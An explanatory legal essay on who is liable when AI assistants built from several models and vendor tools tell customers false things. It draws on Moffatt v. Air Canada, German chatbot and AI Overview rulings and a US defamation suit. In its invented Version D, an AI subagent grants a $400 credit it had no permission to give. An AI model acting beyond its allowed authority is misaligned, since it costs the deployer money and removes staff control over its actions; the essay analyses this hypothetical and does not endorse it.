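# Who is liable when an AI component speaks for the company that deploys it

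## How several AI components produce one company's answer

Many companies now use AI assistants to answer customers in the company's name. One assistant often combines several AI models with search tools and databases, and outside firms supply some of these parts. Any part can put a false statement or an unapproved promise into the reply. If a customer relies on it and loses money, a court may have to decide whether the company is liable, and the company may then seek part of the cost from a supplier.

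Few rules address this situation directly, so lawyers mostly rely on older law: contract law, negligence law and agency law, which governs when one person's acts bind another. Most of it is common law, which courts in the United States, Canada, England and some other countries have built up case by case. Those courts had human clerks, brokers and employees in mind, so how far their rules apply to an AI system depends partly on how the system puts an answer together.

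Four parties usually have a stake in the answer. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own name, such as an airline with an assistant on its website. A vendor is an outside firm that builds, configures or supplies part of the system. The model developer trains the underlying language model, and the deployer may never deal with it directly. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes a market in which firms selling specialised AI services mostly take their models from separate providers or adapt open-source ones. The customer asks the question and typically deals only with the deployer.

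### From question to reply

A hypothetical airline has such an assistant. A customer is comparing the airline's $900 ticket with a rival's $650 ticket. She asks the assistant whether she could get any of the $900 back if her plans changed, and it replies that she can reclaim $400 within 90 days. With that refund, the more expensive ticket might cost her only $500, so she buys it. Her plans change and she asks for the $400 within the 90 days, but the airline refuses because it has no such refund policy.

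Her question went first to the orchestrator, the main model, which divides a task, assigns the parts and assembles the answer. It has a list of tools it can call. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* sorts these into tools that fetch data (by querying a database, reading a PDF or searching the web), tools that act (by sending an email or updating a customer's record) and other AI models, such as a refund specialist. A model that receives part of a task this way is an AI subagent.

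The orchestrator may have little information about the subject of a question. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a system for a mine's operations centre in which the orchestrator plans, delegates and writes up the results but has no analytical tools of its own. It picks a component by matching the request against a short description of what each one does. An airline's orchestrator built the same way would hold no refund rules. It would pass the refund part of the question to an AI subagent and work with whatever came back. The subagent may also receive no sign that a customer is waiting for the answer. In the framework that *Orchestral AI* (2026) presents, a request from another model looks the same as a request from a person.

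The AI subagent may then search the airline's policy documents, call a refund-rules service that a vendor runs, or search the open web. It usually sends back a condensed version of its findings. In an article that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described condensing as the main benefit of AI subagents in its Research feature, where several of them search at once and summarize their findings for the lead model. Condensing also makes it easy to lose track of where a sentence came from. Unless the developers required a label for each source, the orchestrator receives a line from the airline's own conditions in the same form as a line from a travel blog.

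Finally, a model writes the reply. *Towards Scalable Customization and Deployment of Multi-Agent Systems for Enterprise Applications* (2026) describes a five-model customer service system for dealerships in which the last model turns raw tool outputs into an explanation for the customer. Another model checks each plan of action against the business's rules and sends faulty plans back for another attempt. This check happens before the plan runs and the explanation is written, so it does little to prevent errors in the explanation itself. *Bridging Search and CRM* (2026) describes a product recommendation system that places its review step just before the user sees the results, which is better suited to catching such errors. Either kind of review still needs a correct rule to compare with. If the only refund rule on file is the one that a vendor forgot to update, the check will let the error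 through.

### Why the customer sees one voice

OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a guide for developers, describes two ways to arrange the models. A manager model can call specialist models and write every reply itself, so that it "keeps ownership of the reply". Or it can hand the conversation to a specialist, which then writes to the customer directly. The customer sees the same chat window either way.

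OpenAI's *Customer Service Agents Demo* uses an airline as its example. One model routes requests to five specialist models. In one sample conversation, a customer changes a seat, asks about the flight's status and asks how many seats the plane has, and a different model handles each request. One specialist answers policy questions, including questions about compensation. Another opens cases and issues hotel and meal credits after a disruption. The technology news site VentureBeat noted in *OpenAI open sourced a new Customer Service Agent framework* that the licence lets any company adapt the code for commercial use.

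Developers often deliberately hide transfers between AI components from the user. OpenAI's *Handoffs* documentation recommends starting each model's instructions with a standard passage, which tells the model that transfers happen in the background and that it should not mention them to the user. Webex, Cisco's calling and contact-centre service, lets companies choose between announced and silent transfers on telephone calls. In an announced transfer, the caller hears about the change, and Webex recommends a distinct voice for the new model. In a silent transfer, the first model says something neutral, such as "Let me take care of that", and Webex recommends keeping the same voice so that the caller experiences one continuous conversation. Hiding transfers can avoid confusing people, but it leaves the airline's customer with no way of telling that the sentence about the $400 came from a different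 component, or from a different company.

Engineers could build a system that shows which components produced an answer. In the mining system, every answer cites the record of which AI subagents the orchestrator called to produce it. Its readers are the mine's own dispatchers, who know the components and can question them. A list of internal calls would mean little to someone buying a ticket, but it would still help the deployer find the source of an error after a complaint. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an overview of business systems, argues that giving each model a narrow role preserves "clarity of function and accountability across its components". Accountability in this engineering sense means being able to find the faulty component, and it leaves open which person or firm has to pay.

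### Four ways to get the same wrong answer

The invented airline's $400 could come from several places, and the law may treat them differently.

| Version | What happens inside the system | Origin of the error |
|---|---|---|
| A | An AI subagent finds no rule on refunds and makes one up | The deployer's own system |
| B | A vendor's tool returns a refund rule that is out of date | The vendor |
| C | An AI subagent copies the rule from a third party's web page | A stranger to the airline |
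| D | An AI subagent grants a $400 credit it had no permission to give, and staff notice and leave it | The deployer's own system, then its staff |

In Versions A, B and C, the customer reads the same sentence, and nothing on her screen shows which version produced it. In Version D, the system also issues a credit, which changes an entry in the airline's accounts, using the kind of access that the refunds specialist in OpenAI's airline demo already has. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, makes the same distinction between language models, which produce content on request, and newer systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. Version D is also the only version in which people at the airline learn of the mistake and do nothing.

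### Principals, legal agents and third parties

If a human clerk had told the customer about the $400, a lawyer would start with agency law. Its basic idea, according to the casebook chapter *Agency Law* (2025), is that the law sometimes treats one person's actions as another person's. The standard American statement of the rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow the Institute's Restatements but do not have to.

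Under the Restatement, an agency relationship arises when one person, the principal, shows that another person, the legal agent, is to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the legal agent agrees. The legal agent owes the principal loyalty. The third party is whoever the legal agent deals with on the principal's behalf. When an airline clerk sells a ticket, the airline is the principal, the clerk is the legal agent and the customer is the third party. The resulting contract binds the airline and the customer but not the clerk.

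What the clerk can do depends first on actual authority, the power to act that the principal has given. Under the Restatement, this covers what the legal agent reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by what the principal has said and done. Instructions never cover everything, so actual authority includes an implied part. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an assistant who must get a document delivered by 10 a.m. for no more than $100 but hasn't been told which courier to use. If the post has been unreliable lately, the assistant probably has authority to choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service. Spending $150 is outside the assistant's authority, and the assistant would have to make up the $50 difference. With permission, a legal agent may also appoint another person as a legal subagent to do part of the work. A legal subagent's position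 has little in common with an AI subagent's.

An airline clerk has no actual authority to promise a refund that the airline does not offer. The airline may still have to honour such a promise under other rules that protect the customer.

The amount the customer can recover also depends on whether she sues in contract or in tort. Contract law enforces exchanged promises, and a court ordinarily tries to put the disappointed side where it would have been had the promise been kept. If the refund was a term of her ticket, she would recover $400. Tort law covers civil wrongs that do not depend on a promise, such as carelessness or fraud, and it tries to put the injured person back where she would have been without the wrong. With a truthful answer, she would presumably have bought the rival's $650 ticket instead of the $900 one, so her loss is $250. She would have to prove a binding promise to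 win in contract, and usually that somebody was at fault to win in tort.

### A program is not a legal agent

Software developers routinely call the model in Version A an agent, but under the Restatement it cannot be a legal agent. Comment e to section 1.04, the section that defines a person, excludes computer programs as both principals and legal agents. *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (Powell, 2020) explains that principals and legal agents must both be persons, meaning anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. Individuals, companies and governments qualify. Animals and objects do not, and the comment places programs with them, as instrumentalities of the people who use them. An article cited in the Restatement's notes argues that a programmed machine owes no duties, has no will or interests of its own, and cannot be sued.

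Agency law also requires agreement, which Gabison and Xian doubt current AI systems can give. They therefore doubt that a genuine agency relationship can form with one. Penalties are a problem too, because a model has no money to lose. The assistant who overspent on the courier has to cover the $50, and that prospect helps keep a human within bounds.

Some writers dispute the comment's position, and its wording leaves some room for a different one, since it describes programs as instrumentalities "at present". Powell argues that the drafters in 2006 had simple automated programs in mind, and that agency law should recognise systems as persons if they can cope with events their makers did not foresee. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the preprint of Kolt's article, cites writers on both sides, including one who holds that a company using a computer as it would use a human agent should be treated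 in law as if it had used one. The preprint suggests a compromise, in which the case for applying agency law grows stronger as systems become more autonomous.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think it is a mistake to treat software as a company's legal agent. They argue that an agent in computer science is a tool that extends what its user can do, whereas a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality. They also fear that legal personhood for software would shield companies from liability, and they point to Air Canada, which suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. This worry has some force even without full personhood. A principal is not liable for acts that go beyond a legal agent's actual or apparent authority, so a company whose software counted as its legal agent could argue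 that the software had exceeded its authority, which it cannot easily argue about a tool.

For now the comment remains the usual starting point. It makes the later questions hard because agency law depends on what a second person believed, agreed to or did wrong, and in Version A only the customer believed in the $400 refund.

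## When courts treat the system's words as the company's own

The simplest way to hold a company responsible for what its AI assistant says is to treat the assistant's words as the company's, a step lawyers call attribution. On this view, the airline in the example told its customer about the $400 itself, as if it had printed the sentence on her ticket. This fits the Restatement's comment that a program is only an instrument of the person who uses it.

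A court that attributes the assistant's words to the airline doesn't need agency law. It need not ask whether the assistant had authority, because authority is something one person gives to another, and here the airline is the only speaker. The customer still has to prove the rest of her claim, such as carelessness or a binding promise. The airline may also object that a vendor built the faulty part, that the error came from a stranger's web page, or that nobody at the airline decided to make the statement.

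A Canadian tribunal treated an AI system's words as the company's own in 2024, and several German courts have since done the same. American courts have not yet decided whether to do so.

### A chatbot as part of a website

The Canadian ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which must handle small claims quickly, cheaply and informally.

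Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the lower prices the airline offers people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could still get the lower price by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer also linked to a page with a different rule, under which the airline accepts no requests after the trip.

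Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee said the bereavement fare was about $380 each way (the sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). There was no evidence that they discussed applying after the trip. Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and $845.38 for the flight home, and applied for the lower fare the day before flying back. The two sides emailed for months but never settled. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had also supplied the link.

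Moffatt had no lawyer and simply argued that they had relied on the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated this as a claim for negligent misrepresentation. He took the five required elements of that claim from *Queen v. Cognos Inc.*, a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada ruling.

| Element | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| The speaker owed the listener a duty of care | Air Canada owed one because it was selling a service to a consumer |
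| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's answer conflicted with the airline's own page on bereavement travel |
| The speaker made it negligently | Air Canada did not take reasonable care to make sure that the chatbot was accurate |
| The listener reasonably relied on it | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full price |

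Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers rejected this argument in a single paragraph. He took the airline to be treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for all the information on that site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

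The Civil Resolution Tribunal applied neither apparent authority nor vicarious liability, though commentators often cite the case for one or the other. On liability, it decided only whether Air Canada had negligently misrepresented the procedure for claiming the fare. The words "agents, servants, or representatives" appear only where Rivers summarises the airline's argument. To rule on apparent authority, the tribunal would have had to examine what Air Canada had done to make customers think the chatbot could speak for it on fares. Vicarious liability would have required a wrong by someone other than Air Canada, and the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

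The tribunal had little evidence for its finding of carelessness. Air Canada did not say what kind of program the chatbot was, and the tribunal's reasons mention no evidence of how the airline had tested it. The conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the program may well have been a simpler one with prepared answers. Rivers mainly asked why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and why the page on bereavement travel was more trustworthy than the chatbot. Those are good questions for an airline that offers no evidence, but the ruling gives little guidance on how much testing would have been enough. A court that treats a chatbot's words as the company's own may still have to decide whether liability requires fault and, if so, what counts as fault.

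With taxes and charges, two bereavement fares would have cost $979.48. Rivers put the price Moffatt had paid at $1,630.36 and awarded the difference, $650.88. He added $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02. The award seems to be $10 too low, because the two ticket prices he lists add up to $1,640.36. Air Canada also wanted credit for a $200 coupon it had offered, but Rivers deducted nothing because Moffatt had not accepted the coupon.

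Rivers applied the tort measure, but Moffatt still received about what the chatbot's answer had promised. The tort and contract measures will not always give such similar amounts, and for the customer in the invented example they differ by $150.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decisions carry little authority and do not bind the courts. Moffatt appeared without a lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. The airline also relied on its tariff, which contains its conditions of carriage, but never filed the relevant part, so Rivers held that it had not proved any defence based on the contract. If an airline did file its conditions, a court would at least have to consider them. Other judges can still use the comparison with an ordinary web page, which is persuasive because anyone would expect an airline to be responsible for a false refund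 rule on its own page.

### A vendor's chatbot with correct sources

Air Canada never explained where its chatbot's answer came from. In Germany, Aesthetify GmbH did explain its chatbot's error, and the explanation would have been a good one if the origin of the error mattered. The company offers beauty treatments such as Botox injections and laser therapy. *A chatbot gone astray*, by the law firm Härting, recounts that Aesthetify put an AI chatbot on its website to answer visitors' questions in real time.

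Aesthetify's two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. Neither is a *Facharzt* in plastic surgery, a title German doctors earn by completing recognised specialist training and passing an examination. In April 2025 the chatbot answered yes when asked whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked which title they held, it answered "specialists in aesthetic medicine", and to a third question it answered "specialists in aesthetic treatments". Neither of these titles exists. All three answers ended with an offer to book an appointment.

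A consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, sent the company a formal warning a week later. The company switched the chatbot off at once, then had it instructed to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word *Facharzt* and had a filter added that removes the word from answers. It admitted that the answers had been false and attributed them to a technical oversight. But it refused to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the statements reappeared, or to pay the €260 that the association charged for the warning.

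The association sued in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm. Courts at this level mostly hear appeals, but under German law consumer associations file suits of this kind there directly. The only higher court for civil cases is the Federal Court of Justice.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked on its own, by calculating statistical probabilities, so no human being had decided to give these answers. It also argued that nobody could tell whether the answers came from the wording of the questions, faulty training data or a missing safeguard. According to the company, a vendor, Curia Consulting GmbH, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot using only Aesthetify's web pages and FAQs. Both sides agreed that those pages contained nothing false about the directors' qualifications. The case was therefore close to Version A, in which the system makes up a rule that no document contains,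 except that a vendor had built the system.

On 12 May 2026 the court ruled for the association on every point. It applied Germany's Unfair Competition Act, which forbids misleading commercial conduct. To get an injunction under the act, the association did not have to show that a patient had believed the chatbot or lost money, or that Aesthetify was at fault. The main dispute was whether the chatbot's answers were Aesthetify's conduct.

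The judges held that the chatbot's words were the company's own, mainly because the company had control. Aesthetify ran the chatbot on its own site and could decide how it dealt with the public. The company had stopped the false titles without difficulty by adding an instruction and a filter, so the judges concluded that it must have been able to set limits all along, even if nobody there checked individual answers. They saw the chatbot as only a technical means for the company to communicate with possible patients.

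The repair is good evidence that the company could control the chatbot on this subject, but weaker evidence that it could have done so on every subject a visitor might raise. Fixing an error after a complaint is much easier than preventing it, and the company would know to filter for the word *Facharzt* only after learning that the chatbot got that word wrong.

The court rejected the "black box" defence for reasons that do not depend on the repair. The judges accepted that outsiders cannot follow how the chatbot reaches an answer and that no human decides on individual answers. They compared it with an online contract generator that the Federal Court of Justice had considered in 2021. Nobody worked on the individual contracts, which the software put together from customers' input, but the higher court still treated the drafting as an act of the company behind the software. For the Hamm judges,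 it was enough that Aesthetify and its contractor had decided to put this chatbot, set up in this way, on the website.

The judges recognized that the comparison was imperfect, because people had written the generator's blocks of text in advance, whereas the chatbot may have composed its own sentences. They replied that both programs handled each request without human help, and that the chatbot also drew on material its operator had supplied. The second point adds little support here, because the supplied material was correct and did not contain the false titles. The first is enough for the result if one accepts that a company that automates its answers is responsible for the wrong ones as well as the right ones.

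Aesthetify also argued for the more lenient rules that apply to businesses such as online marketplaces, which can be liable for other people's violations if they neglect a duty to check. The court refused because the chatbot was not another person and the company had committed the violation itself. The judges added that the company would have lost under the lenient rules too. People considering a cosmetic procedure want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and the company advertised the specialist titles of other doctors it employed, so it should have expected the question and tested the answer before the chatbot went online. Aesthetify was also legally responsible for the contractor that set up the chatbot, so hiring a vendor was no defense against the association's claim, even if the company could later recover money from the vendor. The judges left open whether the outcome would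 change if a user provoked a false answer with a slanted question.

The injunction forbids the company to give its directors any of the three titles. Each culpable breach carries a fine of up to €250,000 or, if the fine cannot be collected, detention of the managing directors for up to six months. The court issued the injunction even though the chatbot had been repaired, because German courts generally presume that a violation may recur until the offender signs an undertaking to stop, backed by a penalty. Aesthetify also has to pay the €260 and the costs of the case. Patients received nothing, and a patient who had paid for treatment because of the false title would have to bring their own claim.

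The judgment may change, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The law firm CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not final as of June 2026. If the higher court agrees with Hamm, its reasoning would also apply to Version B, in which a vendor's tool returns an outdated refund rule. The airline cannot see inside the tool, but it chose to connect the tool to its assistant and can disconnect it.

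### Answers written from other people's pages

Version C is harder, because the false refund rule comes from someone else's website and the airline's system only passes it on. Search engines have defended themselves on similar grounds for years, and German courts have largely accepted the defence for ordinary lists of links. In 2026 two of them considered whether it also covers AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries of web pages that Google displays above its search results.

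The first ruling came on 28 May from the Munich Regional Court I, a trial court, in LG München I (2026) (LG is short for *Landgericht*, or regional court). The claimants were a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. In January, someone searched Google for the name of the publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It connected the publishers with unrelated firms. According to the overview, the publishers lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, demanded money from people who had already paid, and changed names to avoid detection. It ended with advice for victims. One of the linked sources, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publishers.

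The publishers complained to Google in early February, first by letter and email and then through Google's online form. Google asked for more information three weeks later. The publishers applied for an interim injunction, a provisional order that a court can make before a full trial.

German law lets people demand an end to interference with their reputation even when the interferer is not at fault. The courts distinguish between a direct interferer, who causes the harm by their own conduct, and an indirect one, who only contributes to it. They have usually treated search engine operators as indirect interferers. Under a 2018 ruling of the Federal Court of Justice, these operators have to act only after someone alerts them to a violation that is obvious at first sight. Google argued that the same rule should apply here, since its overview merely summarised what other websites contained and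 the links made this plain to readers.

The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) treated Google as a direct interferer and the overview as Google's own content. The AI had done more than display results, because it had answered the query in its own words, under its own headings and with its own recommendations. The judges gave the most weight to the fact that the overview made claims found in none of the linked pages. The court reasoned that Google had to accept the results as its own because it had introduced the AI and only it could influence the algorithms.

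The judges explained why the leniency towards search engines did not apply to AI overviews. The Federal Court of Justice had spared search engines from checking every page because the internet would be unusable without them and because their operators have no contact with the people who write the pages. Overviews are a convenience, since people can find their way through the internet with links alone. Google could also check an overview against the pages it came from without contacting anyone. Under the old rule, the publishers could not have sued the linked websites for claims those websites had never made, and Google would have had to act only if the falsehood was obvious. The court also rejected the argument that users know they should check AI answers.

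The ruling is also relevant to Version C, where the assistant repeats a false rule that appears on somebody's page, because it covered more than invented claims. Some of the accusations, such as that nobody could reach the publishers by telephone, may have come from customers' comments on review sites. The judges held Google responsible for those too, because it had used the comments to formulate its own statements, which the comments did not contain in that form. An airline's assistant does much the same when it rewrites a travel blog's mistake as a refund rule.

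The judges also had to weigh the publishers' reputation against Google's freedom of expression. They gave Google's side less weight because the opinions came from an algorithm and so did not express any person's conviction. This reasoning is in slight tension with the rest of the judgment, since the court treated the overview as Google's own statement when deciding liability but mostly as part of Google's business when considering free speech. The two positions can be reconciled because commercial statements often receive weaker protection, but they leave a company in Google's position fully liable for its system's statements with less than full free-speech protection for them.

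Google lost on most of the claims. The court refused to forbid the assertion that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector, because it was not damaging enough to make Google prove it true and the publishers had not shown it to be false. The court also refused to forbid an accusation that appeared in neither overview and was at most a conclusion readers might draw. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs. Deutsche Welle reported on 12 June that the ruling was not final and that Google intended to appeal (Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

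Four days after the Munich judgment, the Berlin Regional Court II took a different view of the same feature in LG Berlin II (2026). It refused a perfume distributor an injunction to stop AI Overviews, and the related AI Mode, from naming its brands next to cheap imitations. EU trade mark law required the distributor to show that Google was using the brand names in its own commercial communication, and the court found that it was not. The judges reasoned that an ordinary user sees an overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own, so Google had no need to distance itself from the text. They thought this would be true even if the AI did not expressly refer to its sources. They also found that Google does not steer what an overview contains, since that depends on what other people have published and how well it matches the query. The distributor's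 competition law claim also failed, because a perfume seller and a search engine do not compete.

Lawyers disagree about how far the two rulings conflict. *KI Flash* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that they need not contradict each other. Both courts asked whether the text looked like a search result or a statement by the provider, and the Berlin texts stayed close to the pages they linked to, while the Munich texts went well beyond them. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), from the law firm Grünecker, sees two markedly different approaches and prefers Berlin's, arguing that attributing every generated answer to the provider could greatly expand liability and encourage providers to suppress too much.

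The first reading is right about the outcomes, because the legal tests differ, and a company can publish a sentence as its own without using a brand name in it to promote its own business. But the courts contradict each other on control. The Munich judges found that only Google can influence the algorithms behind the overviews, while the Berlin judges found that Google has no decisive influence on what the overviews contain. Both findings are partly true, because Google designs the system but doesn't choose the words of any particular answer. The Hamm judges faced the same mixture of facts and thought that designing and running the system was enough.

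In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a post on a University of Oxford law blog, Vetrugno describes the German rulings as converging. Besides the Munich and Hamm rulings, he cites two from September 2025. A Frankfurt court accepted this kind of liability in principle under competition law, and a Hamburg court applied the law on personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. He concludes that a business which lets generative AI answer the public on its behalf now "owns what that system says". That conclusion goes further than the rulings. His post does not discuss the Berlin judgment, and the Hamm and Munich rulings were both open to appeal. He expects the Federal Court of Justice to return to the question in the Hamm case.

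Even if the Berlin view prevailed for search engines, it would be of limited use to an airline. The Berlin judges relied on what people expect from a search engine, which is meant to lead them to other people's pages. Someone who asks an airline's assistant about the airline's refunds expects the airline's own rules. The airline would have a better argument if its assistant displayed the passage as a quotation from a named travel blog, with a link, and made no recommendation, but few assistants that aim to speak in one voice would present a refund rule that way.

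### The question an American court left open

In the United States, the main disputes over false AI statements have been about defamation, which means damaging someone's reputation by telling others something false about them. The people suing are usually not customers, but they too must first establish who made the statement.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025. According to the Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), which had to take his allegations as true at this stage, he discovered in December 2023 that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee tried to help him, but wrote two months later that she had failed and had resigned. His complaint lists 22 false statements that Google's AI products allegedly made about him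 between August and October 2025, including that several women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of these statements are true.

Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck had not alleged facts showing that he had suffered damage, that anyone else had received the statements, or that Google had acted with "actual malice". Because of a 1964 Supreme Court ruling, public figures in the United States have to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion in full on 24 July 2026.

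The decision only weakly supports attribution. Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI system's output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on whether Starbuck's claims are viable in what she called "the murky waters of defamation law in this context". Suits also get past this stage easily in Delaware, because a judge asks only whether success is possible. The Delaware Superior Court is a trial court, and its ruling meant the case could move on to discovery, where the two sides exchange evidence.

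Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the AI products themselves. He alleges that Google's AI admitted to giving 2,843,917 users false statements about him and to a deliberate bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that such an admission is unreliable, since most of the complaint accuses the same AI of inventing things. Google seems right about the number, because a language model normally has no access to a count of its past answers. Adams still would not dismiss the theory of deliberate bias before discovery. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that she thought it premature to rule out that the AI could review and understand its own programming. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot, but he dropped that case.

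Google's three grounds for dismissal did not include Section 230, the American statute that protects websites from liability for content that other people supply. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), an episode recorded a few days after the ruling with the law professor Eugene Volokh, discusses why the statute does not protect content that an AI generates. The reasoning resembles the Munich court's. A website that displays a user's comment is passing on somebody else's words, but when a company's AI invents an accusation, there may be no other author to hold responsible.

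Even if a court treats the words as Google's own, that establishes only who made the statement. Starbuck still has to prove what Google knew, and a program's output is poor evidence of that. He therefore relies on the warnings he gave to people at the company, including two letters that reached its legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements on 14 August. The airline's customer would not have to prove actual malice, because carelessness is enough for negligent misrepresentation, but she would still need evidence of what people at the airline did or failed to do before the assistant told her about the $400.

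## Apparent authority: what the customer could reasonably believe

Agency law also protects the airline's customer. Suppose a human clerk had promised her the $400 against instructions. The promise would still bind the airline if the airline had given her good reason to think its clerks could make such promises. Lawyers would say the clerk had apparent authority.

Much of the apparent authority rule suits AI assistants, because it depends on what a company shows its customers and not on its internal arrangements. But apparent authority is a power held by a person, and the Restatement does not treat a program as a person. A court could therefore find the customer's belief reasonable and still have trouble applying the rule.

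### The four elements

Under section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an "agent or other actor" has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the actor has authority to act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to the principal's manifestations.

A manifestation is anything the principal says or does that conveys something about the actor to others, such as putting a clerk in uniform behind the ticket desk. The third party must also believe that the actor has authority, so the rule does not help a customer who knows that clerks cannot grant refunds. The belief must be reasonable, and it must come from the manifestation, not from a rumour or the clerk's own claims about his authority.

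Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, was the Restatement's Reporter, or chief drafter. She explains in *Agency in the Alternatives* that apparent authority "looks outward", whereas other rules look inward at the relationship between the principal and the agent. This helps customers because a principal who regrets a deal may deny having approved it, and an outsider can seldom prove what the two said to each other. The airline's customer would have the same difficulty, since only the airline and its vendors know whether the assistant's instructions allowed a $400 goodwill payment.

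American courts vary in how they state the test. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency* (2025), a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, also requires the outsider to have relied on the principal's conduct to their detriment, which Section 2.03 does not. The customer in the example satisfies both versions because she bought the more expensive ticket. Someone who would have bought that ticket anyway would satisfy only the Restatement's version.

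### Why an agent cannot vouch for itself

The Ninth Circuit's instruction adds that apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* illustrates this with a 2006 case. CSX Transportation, a railway company, received an e-mail from Albert Arillotta, who wanted to buy scrap railcars. His address ended in the name of a company called Recovery Express. CSX let him take the cars apart in its yard and haul them away, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. Arillotta's own firm no longer existed by the time CSX went to court, so CSX sued Recovery Express, which had shared its office with him and given him the e-mail address.

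A federal court in Massachusetts ruled for Recovery Express without a trial. Most of what linked Arillotta to the company had come from Arillotta himself. Recovery Express had given him the e-mail address, but that showed only that he had some connection to the company. If an address were enough, the court reasoned, a night watchman with a company e-mail account could sign the same contracts as the president.

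English courts apply the same principle. Hill Dickinson's *Court finds fraudster did not have apparent authority to contract* (2025) describes a sale of aircraft engines in which the buyer paid the price into a fraudster's account. The buyer argued that the fraudster had appeared to act for the seller. The High Court rejected this argument because apparent authority requires a representation by the principal. Without that requirement, a fraudster could bind any company by claiming to work for it, and the company could not prevent it.

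If a human clerk tells a customer "I'm allowed to approve this refund", the remark adds nothing to the clerk's authority. The effect is less clear when an airline's assistant displays the same sentence. If a court attributes the assistant's words to the airline, the sentence counts as a manifestation by the airline. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) takes roughly this view and treats a chatbot's outputs as "part of the information the airline holds out to the public". A court can treat the assistant like a clerk, whose claims about its own authority do not count, or like a sign on the wall, whose words all count, but doing both in the same case would be inconsistent. Treating the assistant like a sign also makes apparent authority largely unnecessary.

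### What the airline shows its customer

Even if the assistant's words about itself do not count, the airline has made other manifestations. It put its logo on the chat window, placed the window on its own website and gave the assistant a name or role. Some of these are stronger evidence of authority than others. The court in the railcar case compared the e-mail address to business cards and stationery, which show a connection with a company but not what the holder may do for it. DeMott contrasts them with a title, which does show what the holder may do. By this reasoning, a logo alone proves little about authority over refunds, while the name "Refunds Assistant" on the page where customers request refunds proves a good deal. A general assistant that invites customers to ask about anything falls somewhere in between, although the airline then has little ground to object when customers ask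 the assistant about refunds.

A principal can also make a manifestation by staying silent. In the English Court of Appeal's *Giwa v JNFX Ltd* (2025), a currency broker arranged ten exchanges of Nigerian naira for US dollars through JNFX, a payments company. He dealt with Mr Mervyn, who used a JNFX e-mail address and headed notepaper and signed himself "Head of Global Markets". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Of Appeal Finds PSP Liable For Deceitful Representations Made By Agent* (2025), the dollars for the early deals arrived, later payments were late or short, and eventually 7.9 billion naira was paid for which no dollars were received.

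The judges accepted that Mervyn could not give himself authority. But JNFX's directors had received copies of his e-mails to the broker without objecting, and had confirmed the business relationship to the broker directly. The court held JNFX liable for Mervyn's false promise about the tenth deal. It sent the claims over the first nine to trial, because it was less clear that he had been dishonest from the start. It also rejected the argument that the broker should have made more enquiries, because a third party has to check an agent's authority only if something gives them reason to doubt it.

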